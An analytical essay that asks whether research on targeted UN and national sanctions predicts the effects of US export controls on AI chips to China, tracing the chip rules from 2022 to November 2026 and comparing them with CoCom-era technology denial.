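# Do Targeted Sanctions Predict the Effects of Export Controls on AI Chips?

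## What targeted sanctions and chip export controls are

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one state, or a group of states, imposes on another. Scholars call the state that imposes them the sender and the other state the target. Targeted sanctions, also called smart sanctions, apply to named people, firms, sectors or goods and are meant to leave the rest of the economy alone. An export control requires a government licence to sell or transfer specified goods, software or technology to specified buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models.

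Targeted sanctions and chip export controls are both meant to press or weaken a government while sparing ordinary people. Researchers have decades of evidence about sanctions but only four years of it about chip controls, so they might use the sanctions record to predict the effects of chip controls. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how each policy works.

### From embargo to list

Comprehensive sanctions restrict most trade and finance with a country. The best-known modern case is the UN embargo on Iraq. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which barred member states from buying Iraqi goods, selling to Iraq or sending money there, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council tied the end of the embargo to Iraqi disarmament. The embargo lasted until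 May 2003.

An embargo of this kind is meant to make the population suffer, which puts pressure on the rulers to give way. In Iraq, most households came to depend on a food ration run by the government, so scarcity gave the government new power over them. This is a case of shielding, in which a target government protects favoured firms or agencies from a restriction in ways that harm everyone else.

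The Council tried to repair the embargo before senders gave up on this kind of sanction. Its oil-for-food programme, authorised in 1995, let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. But reports of civilian deaths continued, and two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Baghdad, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN Secretary-General, had already called sanctions a "blunt instrument" in 1995 and asked whether hurting vulnerable groups was a legitimate way to put pressure on their leaders.

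Between 1998 and 2003 the Swiss, German and Swedish governments brought together diplomats, lawyers and bankers to work out how to freeze an individual's assets, or stop an individual's travel, in terms that national courts and banks could apply. The UN Security Council was already imposing targeted sanctions. In 1998 it froze the assets of the leaders of UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, and banned the diamonds that paid for its war. In 1999 it froze Taliban funds and grounded Taliban aircraft. Every sanctions regime the Council has created since 1994 has been targeted, although individual states still run comprehensive embargoes, as the United States does against Cuba.

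Targeted sanctions vary widely in how many people they affect. An asset freeze on a general affects very few people, while a ban on a country's oil exports affects everyone who lives off the state budget. Narrow measures can also have wider effects through overcompliance, which is when firms or banks refuse lawful business because they fear breaking a restriction. Collateral harm is any loss to people or firms that the sender did not mean to hurt.

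Sanctions also differ in purpose. Some are meant to coerce, or change the target's decision, such as an asset freeze that the sender offers to lift after a fair election. Others constrain the target by limiting what it can do, even if it doesn't change its mind, as an arms embargo does. Others mostly signal by expressing a norm, such as a travel ban on an official who never travels. One measure can serve several of these aims, and senders are not always candid about which they intend.

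### Compute, and how regulators measure it

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for this work. It performs far more multiplications at once than an ordinary processor, and it sits next to fast memory that supplies it with data. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, released its H100 chip in 2022, and the H100 has since become a standard point of comparison.

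An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one H100 chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations, roughly 1,979 trillion operations a second. "8-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. A chip with half the H100's peak 8-bit speed counts as half an H100-equivalent.

American regulators use a related measure, total processing performance, or TPP. They multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and take the highest result the chip can reach. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so dividing a TPP threshold by 15,800 roughly converts it to H100s. Both measures ignore memory. Nvidia's later H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, but it moves data to and from memory about 40 per cent faster, which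 matters a good deal for running large models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the chip rules. It controls sales by granting or refusing licences. For some sales it applies a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal, and for others it decides case by case. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan.

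### The American chip rules since October 2022

The Bureau released the first rule on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes that rule as a set of controls on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. The rule required a licence to sell a chip to China if it both had a processing score of 4,800 or more, on the scale now called TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, met both thresholds. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with nearly the same calculating power as the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips.

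The October 2023 package, which took effect on 17 November, dealt with those designs. It kept the China-wide licence requirement while closing loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). The Bureau dropped the test of link speed. Chips were now controlled if they scored at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 TPP with a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. For chips in a band below these thresholds, starting at 2,400 TPP for most designs, sellers needed a licence or had to notify the Bureau in advance. The package also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries and to any firm, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations,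 which includes China).

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement in tiers. Close allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries faced refusal. Most other countries each had a default allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights (the trained internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. The replacement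 took eighteen months, during which the Diffusion Rule remained formally in place but was not enforced.

Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, or 15 per cent of an H100's, and its density is low enough to keep it out of the lower band as well, but its memory is fast. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China needed a licence, this time basing the requirement on the chip's memory and link speed. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

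President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau turned this into policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. The rule moved applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, about 1.3 H100s, and below 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. It set conditions:

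- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, Russia and Iran among them.

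Sales to Chinese firms' data centres outside China stayed under the presumption of denial, so a Chinese company could now hope to receive an H200 in Shanghai but should have expected a refusal for the same chip in Kuala Lumpur.

Some exporters doubted that the offshore part still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the relevant clause into a section that the government was no longer enforcing. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the November 2023 licence requirement remained in force, in every destination outside the United States, for firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau. The guidance introduced no new threshold, and it let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

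Policy both tightened and loosened that summer. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence (*News and Updates*, 2026).

All these rules governed the movement of hardware and did not cover renting it remotely. The Bureau had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia.

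The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule released on 16 November 2026, narrows that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. (The rule uses the term "SI chips" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which is small compared with the clusters that train leading models. Data centres that already served such customers on that scale have 90 days from 19 November, when the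 rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, and exempts American-owned buyers in those countries if the seller reports the transactions. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The long delay before the repeal allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

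On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, which put the January licensing arrangement in doubt (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Congress may also take some of the decision away from the administration. In July lawmakers moved to add three China-focused export measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing protested against (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed stronger chip restrictions for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, was not yet law on 5 December. It would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200,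 for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

### How the two instruments compare

A typical targeted sanction cuts off many kinds of dealings with a particular person or organisation, whereas chip export controls restrict particular products. A Chinese university may still buy any processor below the thresholds, along with American software, aircraft parts or soybeans, if other rules allow it. Few economic measures are narrower in what they restrict.

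The chip rules are very broad, applying to every company headquartered in China, including harmless ones. A sanctions list instead names its targets, with reasons and usually some procedure for removal. The Bureau of Industry and Security also keeps a list of names, the Entity List, which works much more like a targeted sanction. In September 2025 it expanded that list to cover firms at least half owned by listed ones, much as the US Treasury has long done with its financial sanctions. It then suspended the expansion, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne reported that Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters the November rule would affect China much more than adding a single name to the Entity List. She is probably right, because a new firm with a different name can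 replace a listed one, while a headquarters is harder to move.

Sanctions and chip controls also differ in their stated aims. Most sanctions regimes attach a demand, and the target can in principle end the sanctions by meeting it. The chip rules contain no such demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the November rule as a way to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and cites the dangers of weapons development and cyber-espionage. In the terms used for sanctions, that is an attempt to constrain. The official aim has shifted somewhat, however. The January rule's justification for H200 sales was the need to preserve American technological superiority, a relative goal that is compatible with substantial sales to China. The administration also released the November rule three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, and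 it had used technology restrictions ahead of earlier high-level meetings. A restriction that one side can trade away in a negotiation has some coercive use, even if its official aim is to constrain.

Exemptions show what each sender worries about. Sanctions regimes exempt food, medicine and humanitarian work because senders saw civilians suffer in Iraq when those exemptions failed. The chip rules exempt uses and owners that the Bureau considers safe, including the "commercial recommender systems" of online shops and social media companies, American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries, and approved buyers in the Emirates.

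The targets also differ in size. Sanctions usually target a rebel movement, a circle of officials or a state with a small economy. China has the world's second-largest economy, its own chip industry and a government willing to subsidise it, and the sender's own companies badly want to keep China as a customer. Few cases in the sanctions record resemble this, which is the most obvious reason to be wary of averages drawn from that record.

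### From a refused sale to a change in capability

A refused export licence weakens someone's AI only if several other things happen afterwards, and the restriction can fail at any of those steps.

The refusal stops one sale by one route. Leakage, meaning restricted goods or services that reach the target despite the restriction, makes up part of the loss. Some of it is illegal, as when smugglers relabel servers, and some was entirely lawful at the time, like the rented data centres in Malaysia. Substitution makes up another part, through domestic production, another supplier or a different method. What remains is the shortfall in compute:

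*shortfall = compute that buyers would have obtained without the rule − (licensed sales + leakage + substitute chips)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese firms would have bought 100 units of compute without the rule. With the rule in place, they obtain 20 under licence, 15 through leakage and 30 from domestic factories that would not otherwise have made them. The shortfall is 35, whereas counting only licensed purchases would put it at 80. What firms would have bought without the rule is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it. The additional domestic production is also hard to estimate, because China was already building up its chip industry before 2022.

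A shortfall in compute must then produce a difference in capability, usually measured as capability lag, the time by which the target's best AI models trail the leading ones. A laboratory can make up for missing chips by substituting a different method, such as one that trains a model with half the computation. If the controls have a military purpose, the lag in the best commercial models must also carry over to what the armed forces can use. The controls impose costs at every stage on Chinese users and firms, on American companies that lose sales, and on third countries such as Malaysia, whose data centres now need licences.

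### What a transfer requires

A transfer uses evidence about one policy to predict the effects of another. It is justified only if the same mechanism operates in both cases and the conditions that mechanism depends on are present in the new case, not merely because the policies resemble each other or share a name.

Research on sanctions commonly finds that targeted sanctions seldom make a government change its policy. They are meant to do so by taking money or standing from people who belong to the leadership or can press it to reconsider. Chip controls don't need that mechanism to achieve their stated aim. They could succeed without any change in Beijing's policy, or cause plenty of pain and still fail. The finding therefore predicts little about whether the controls constrain China, though it would matter if Washington began to use them as a bargaining tool.

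Shielding is a better candidate. It needs a government that can identify the firms it values and favour them, and China's government can do both. The mechanism and its conditions seem to be in place, so the sanctions record gives some reason to expect scarce chips to go first to the users the state cares about most. Those may be the same users the Bureau has in mind.

Overcompliance carries over only partly from sanctions to chip controls. Banks turn away lawful customers in sanctioned countries because the business is worth little to them and the possible fine is enormous. Chip sellers also fear fines, but a lawful sale of AI chips to China can be worth billions of dollars. Nvidia responded to the 2022 and 2023 rules by designing new products just below the thresholds so that it could keep selling there. A small data-centre operator in Thailand with one Chinese tenant may well turn that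 tenant away, as a bank would.

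## How often targeted sanctions change a government's conduct

When the UN Security Council has used targeted sanctions to change a target's behaviour, it has got most of what it demanded about one time in ten. That estimate comes from a research project by more than fifty scholars and officials between 2009 and 2016, according to the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. Earlier researchers had mostly pooled targeted sanctions with full embargoes and with measures that single governments imposed, so nobody could say how targeted sanctions performed on their own.

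### How researchers graded the UN's sanctions

A UN sanctions regime can last for decades while its purpose changes. The sanctions on Somalia began in 1992, and twenty years later the Security Council was using them against different people for different reasons. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) therefore divides each regime into episodes, periods in which the purpose, targets and context stayed much the same.

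They graded coercion, constraint and signalling separately in each episode, first scoring the outcome from 1 to 5. For coercion, a target that ignored the Council scored 1, one that made significant concessions scored 3, and one that met most of the Council's objectives scored 4. For constraint, a 2 meant that the target faced extra costs it could easily manage. A 4 meant that it faced higher costs and made minor changes of strategy, or that it showed signs of difficulty.

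The researchers then graded how much the sanctions had contributed to that outcome, from 0 if they strengthened the target to 5 if they mattered more than anything else. An episode counted as effective only if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, the grade for sanctions that reinforced other measures. Libya scored 4 for coercion between 1999 and 2003. Its government handed over two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, paid compensation and renounced terrorism, though not on the exact terms the Council had set.

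Biersteker and Hudáková (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, give the final results for 63 episodes in 23 regimes:

| Grade | Coercion | Constraint | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

The 10 per cent figure represents five successes in about fifty attempts. Sanctions helped bring about elections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and in Côte d'Ivoire. They helped persuade rebels in Sierra Leone to admit UN peacekeepers, and helped persuade Eritrea to stop arming the Somali militia al-Shabaab. The fifth success appears to be Libya. In every case, a small state or an armed group faced a specific demand. Five successes are also a weak basis for a forecast, since an underlying rate between roughly 3 and 22 per cent could plausibly produce them.

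In preliminary results from 2012, which covered 56 episodes, sanctions were effective at coercion in 13 per cent of episodes, at constraint in 42 per cent and at signalling in 43 per cent. The final figures were lower. The addition of seven episodes cannot explain the fall, because the number of effective constraint episodes dropped from 22 to 16, so the researchers must have regraded some of the old cases. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium had warned that such databases contain "thousands of semi-subjective judgments". The hardest is how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome, because the Council never used them alone. Diplomacy accompanied them in 97 per cent of episodes and military force in 55 per cent.

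### Why other datasets report higher rates

The debate relies mainly on three other datasets. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott built the oldest at what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset also records threats that senders never carried out. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its updated version. The largest is the Global Sanctions Data Base. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to review the whole field.

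| Dataset | What it covers | Test of success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | Almost 200 cases, targeted and comprehensive | Policy result (1–4) multiplied by the sanctions' contribution (1–4) reaches 9 | About one in three |
| TIES | Threats and impositions, 1945–2005 | The target changes its policy | About a quarter of imposed sanctions; over half once threats count |
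| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,547 imposed sanctions, 1950–2023 | Official announcements and public documents | Varies by aim; about 40% for human rights |

Some of the gap between these rates and the UN's 10 per cent comes from differences in the cases. The Security Council often acts late, after a war has started or diplomacy has failed. The broader datasets include many narrow disputes in which a large country threatens a small trading partner, and success is easier in those.

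The tests of success also differ. The Global Sanctions Data Base relies heavily on what senders announce when they lift a sanction, and a government that wants to drop a burdensome policy has a reason to announce that it worked. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such declarations when they come after many years, because the sender's aims may have changed.

Unfinished cases also make the success rate hard to measure. The database contains 455 cases in which the sender's aims included defending human rights. About 40 per cent ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a negotiated settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while the remaining 40 per cent were still in force. Sanctions therefore succeeded in two-thirds of the cases that had ended but in only two-fifths of all cases. The lower figure is the safer guide, because a sanction that has been in force for twenty years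 probably isn't about to succeed.

### Threats and the hard cases that remain

Senders usually threaten sanctions before imposing them, and a target that expects to give way under sanctions can avoid them by giving way to the threat. Imposed sanctions therefore fall mostly on targets that were going to resist anyway. A study that counts only imposed sanctions suffers from selection bias because it leaves out many cases in which the threat worked.

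Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Forty would yield if sanctioned, and sixty would hold out regardless. Thirty of the forty expect the sender to follow through and concede at once. The other ten refuse, hoping the sender is bluffing. To keep its future threats believable, the sender sanctions all seventy governments that refused, and those ten then yield. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions finds 10 successes in 70 cases, or 14 per cent, but threats and sanctions together changed the conduct of 40 of the 100 governments.

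The real figures follow this pattern, with the TIES rate rising from about a quarter to over half. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, also conclude that threats work better than imposed sanctions. They describe an imposed sanction as a failed bluff on both sides, because the target misjudged the sender's resolve and the sender failed to convey it.

The higher rate, however, may overstate the effect of sanctions, because a government that concedes quickly may have been about to change course anyway. Senders are also more likely to make threats where they expect results.

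If chip controls rarely succeed at coercion, selection bias probably explains little of that. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the October 2022 rules without first publishing a demand or offering Beijing a way to avoid them, so more pliable targets had no earlier chance to concede and escape the controls. Threats matter in this case only where Washington holds back a further restriction in return for something.

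### Pape's objection, and the reply

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that even the one-in-three rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had counted among 115 cases in their 1990 edition. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no more credible explanation for the concession existed.

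Pape still counted 5 of the cases as successes for sanctions. He attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force, and in 8 more he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concessions. He reclassified 6 as trade disputes or other matters that were not sanctions, and called 3 indeterminate. That left a success rate below 5 per cent.

Elliott replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that Pape had tested a claim nobody had made, that sanctions could completely replace war. Her dataset recorded whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, often alongside military pressure. She also disputed several of Pape's judgments about individual cases. David Baldwin, a political scientist who had long defended economic statecraft, added that a success rate means little without comparing how often the alternatives succeed and how much harm and expense they involve. A sanction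 that works one time in five may still be the best choice if diplomacy alone would fail and an invasion would kill thousands of people.

Pape's and Elliott's standards are both reasonable, but they answer different questions. Pape's is the one a president needs when hoping that sanctions will make a war unnecessary, while Elliott's is the one an official needs when deciding whether to add an asset freeze to a mediation effort. The UN project's researchers followed Elliott in setting their threshold at sanctions that "reinforced other measures". If they had required sanctions to be the decisive factor, the 10 per cent figure would probably have been even lower.

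Pape's test of attribution also applies to chip controls. If Chinese AI trails American AI, the controls are only one possible explanation. American companies also started ahead and had more money to spend on computing. The controls cannot have caused any lag that existed before they began in October 2022.

### Whether targeted measures work better than broad ones

Daniel Drezner's *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011) reviewed the case for smart sanctions and found no systematic evidence that they win more concessions than broader measures. In Drezner's account, they do reliably solve political problems for the governments that impose them. A government under pressure to act can freeze some generals' bank accounts with little harm to its own economy and without being blamed for children going hungry.

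This result is unsurprising because a government gives way only when it minds its losses more than it minds conceding, and targeted sanctions usually impose smaller losses than broad ones. Targeted sanctions can make up for this only if the losses fall on people who can change the policy and cannot pass those losses on to others.

Felbermayr and colleagues are more favourable, stating that smart sanctions usually succeed more often than broad ones. But in the same sentence they report that complete trade sanctions work better than partial ones, which they elsewhere describe as smart by design. These statements are hard to reconcile, and researchers may disagree because they call different measures smart.

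Comparing the UN's 10 per cent with the Peterson Institute's one in three does not show whether targeted sanctions work better or worse than broad ones, because the senders, the tests and the disputes all differ. A fairer comparison would use broad and targeted measures from the same sender, graded the same way, but few such cases exist. Biersteker and Hudáková also grade the UN's comprehensive sanctions on Yugoslavia from 1992 to 1996, which were effective for all three purposes, and two short periods of comprehensive sanctions on Haiti in 1994, which both failed to coerce. With so few cases and such mixed results, Drezner seems right to be agnostic.

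This evidence does not suggest that narrow chip controls would make Beijing more willing to concede than broad ones would. Narrow controls may still do less harm to civilians.

### Which rate could apply to chip controls

From the start, officials have described the main purpose of the controls as constraint. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that in advanced chips the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". When the Bureau announced the first rule three weeks later, it said the controls would restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. In these statements, neither Sullivan nor the Bureau named anything China could do to have the restrictions lifted. The Bureau has made the same kind of case for the November 2026 rule.

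The 10 per cent figure therefore cannot serve as a forecast of whether the controls will achieve their official purpose. The 27 per cent figure for constraint looks more suitable, but it also has problems.

The UN project's researchers gave a 4, the grade for effective constraint, even if the target only faced higher costs and made minor changes of strategy. Chip controls have very likely met that threshold already. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and describes how Chinese laboratories have adapted their methods in response. But it also argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, citing the strong models released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A policy can therefore be graded an effective constraint and still leave its target close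 behind.

Results also varied widely around the average. UN sanctions constrained their targets effectively in two-thirds of counter-terrorism episodes and one-fifth of armed-conflict episodes. They did so in none of the seven episodes aimed at the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, although three of those were rated mixed. Chip controls resemble the nuclear cases far more closely than the counter-terrorism ones, because they try to keep a state from getting a technology rather than stop a terrorist network from moving money through banks.

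The UN's targets were also much weaker than China, which the Security Council could never have sanctioned because China holds a veto. The 27 per cent is how often the UN constrained those weaker targets, with most of the world legally bound to help.

The record becomes more relevant if Washington uses chips to extract concessions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk identify conditions under which coercion tends to work, and China meets few of them:

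- Sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between sender and target exceeds 10 per cent of the target's GDP. China's trade with the United States is far below that.
- About 40 per cent of successes come in the first year, whereas the chip controls have entered their fifth.
- Authoritarian governments resist better than democracies, and single-party states better than regimes built around one ruler.

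The evidence on duration is weaker than it looks, because sanctions that work usually end, while those that fail can continue indefinitely. Restrictions hurt more when the target values the product highly and cannot replace it. This favours the United States, because for several years nobody outside the American supply chain could match Nvidia's best chips. Washington therefore has something Beijing wants, and since 2025 the two governments have given some indication of how much Beijing would give up in return.

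### Chips as bargaining counters

The reversal on the H20 came first, in July 2025, when Washington promised to license the chip it had restricted that April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called it a "negotiating chip" that American officials had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need and which China dominates.

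If those accounts are accurate, Beijing did change a policy in return by agreeing to speed up approvals for magnet exports. But China had imposed the licensing rules on those exports only in April, in response to American tariffs, so each government was easing a restriction it had introduced that spring. Beijing also soon acted as though it placed little value on the American concession. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security flaws in the H20, and they later discouraged companies from buying the chip.

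A clearer exchange followed the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The United States suspended a rule that extended the Entity List to firms owned by companies on the list. China suspended new export controls on rare earths and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China again withdrew countermeasures but made no promise about its military's use of AI or its subsidies for chipmakers.

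The decision to allow H200 sales that December was less of an exchange of concessions. President Trump announced that the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales, and neither government announced a change in Chinese policy in return. Chatham House describes the arrangement as a relaxation with a tariff attached. The United States loosened its restriction largely for its own commercial reasons, which has precedents in the sanctions record. In a 2023 study summarised by Felbermayr and colleagues, Caetano and colleagues found that senders are more likely to abandon trade sanctions than most other kinds, and that targets are less likely to comply with trade sanctions than with financial ones.

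By November 2026 the trade truce depended on an unwritten understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting). The remote-access rule of 16 November strained that understanding days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the rule ran "counter to the consensus" between the two sides. American officials, for their part, complained chiefly that magnets were arriving too slowly. Beijing could also retaliate simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November.

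The reported results of the Shenzhen talks on AI concerned safety. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be a meaningful commitment, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find it in any written statement from the talks. These accounts also did not present either agreement as a condition for access to chips.

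Beijing has changed policies in return for American restraint, but in every clear example the policy was a restriction it had imposed during the dispute. None of these changes affected the conduct that the chip controls address, which is the development of advanced AI and its use by the Chinese state. China could equally be treated as the sender of sanctions, and its coercion has won at least as much in concessions as American coercion has. After China threatened to cut off minerals, Washington postponed or softened several technology restrictions.

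Bargaining with export controls also weakens their ability to constrain China. To reward a concession, Washington has to release chips, which reduces the shortage the controls are meant to create. Frequent reversals discourage concessions, because, as Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe, sanctions targets generally tend to wait when they can see that the sender is undecided. A Chinese official who watched Washington restrict the H20, release it and then approve the stronger H200 within eight months had little reason to make concessions for access that might soon be granted without them.

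The finding about demands applies best to chip controls. A powerful authoritarian state is unlikely to give up an aim it considers vital in order to regain a product, so the sanctions record gives good reason to expect that chip controls will not persuade China to stop pursuing advanced AI. The 10 per cent figure does not carry over, because it describes small states and armed groups. The advantage of threatening restrictions over imposing them does seem to carry over, because the 2026 understanding depended on restrictions that Washington had not yet imposed. The United States has a better chance of getting something from Beijing in exchange for chips if it makes a narrow, checkable request, such as inspections to confirm who is using a licensed shipment, than if it demands that China keep AI out of its armed forces.

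## What earlier attempts to deny technology achieved

Washington uses chip controls mainly to limit what China can build, and governments have tried this kind of denial before. Western countries kept advanced equipment from the Soviet bloc for 45 years, and nuclear exporters have restricted their sales since the 1970s. In 2015 the United States blocked exports of processors for a Chinese supercomputer. Since 2022 a coalition of governments has tried to cut off the electronics that Russia puts into its weapons. These cases resemble chip controls more than asset freezes do, because the sender withholds a product and relies on the target struggling without it.

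The natural measure of success is how long the denial delays the target in gaining a capability. Nobody can observe when the target would have gained it without the denial, so officials and researchers compare the target with a rival, a published plan or its own earlier imports, and each comparison can mislead.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949, the United States and its allies set up an informal arrangement called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It grew to 17 governments, most of them in NATO, whose officials met in Paris to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet Union and its allies. Their lists covered computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and other civilian goods with military uses. The members disbanded CoCom in 1994.

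*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how the Soviet government responded with a huge effort to get the technology anyway. In 1963 the KGB created a directorate to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents abroad were working on this. They set up dummy companies, bribed customs officials and placed people inside Western firms. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

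CoCom's members also granted thousands of exceptions to their export controls every year in the 1970s. Under one of these, an American company, Bryant Grinder, sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of its ballistic missiles.

In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The Takshashila Institution (2026) compares the $17 million price of the nine machines with an American estimate that making up for them would cost $30 billion. This comparison probably overstates the machines' effect, since the Soviet navy was already launching quieter submarines before they arrived in the early 1980s. But the case shows why machine tools are so hard to control, since a shipyard needs only a few and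 can use them for years.

The two main estimates of how much time CoCom gained both come from the US Defense Department. Maurice Mountain, who directed its export control work, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents from a Soviet defector to estimate that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It blamed Soviet acquisition of Western technology for the decline.

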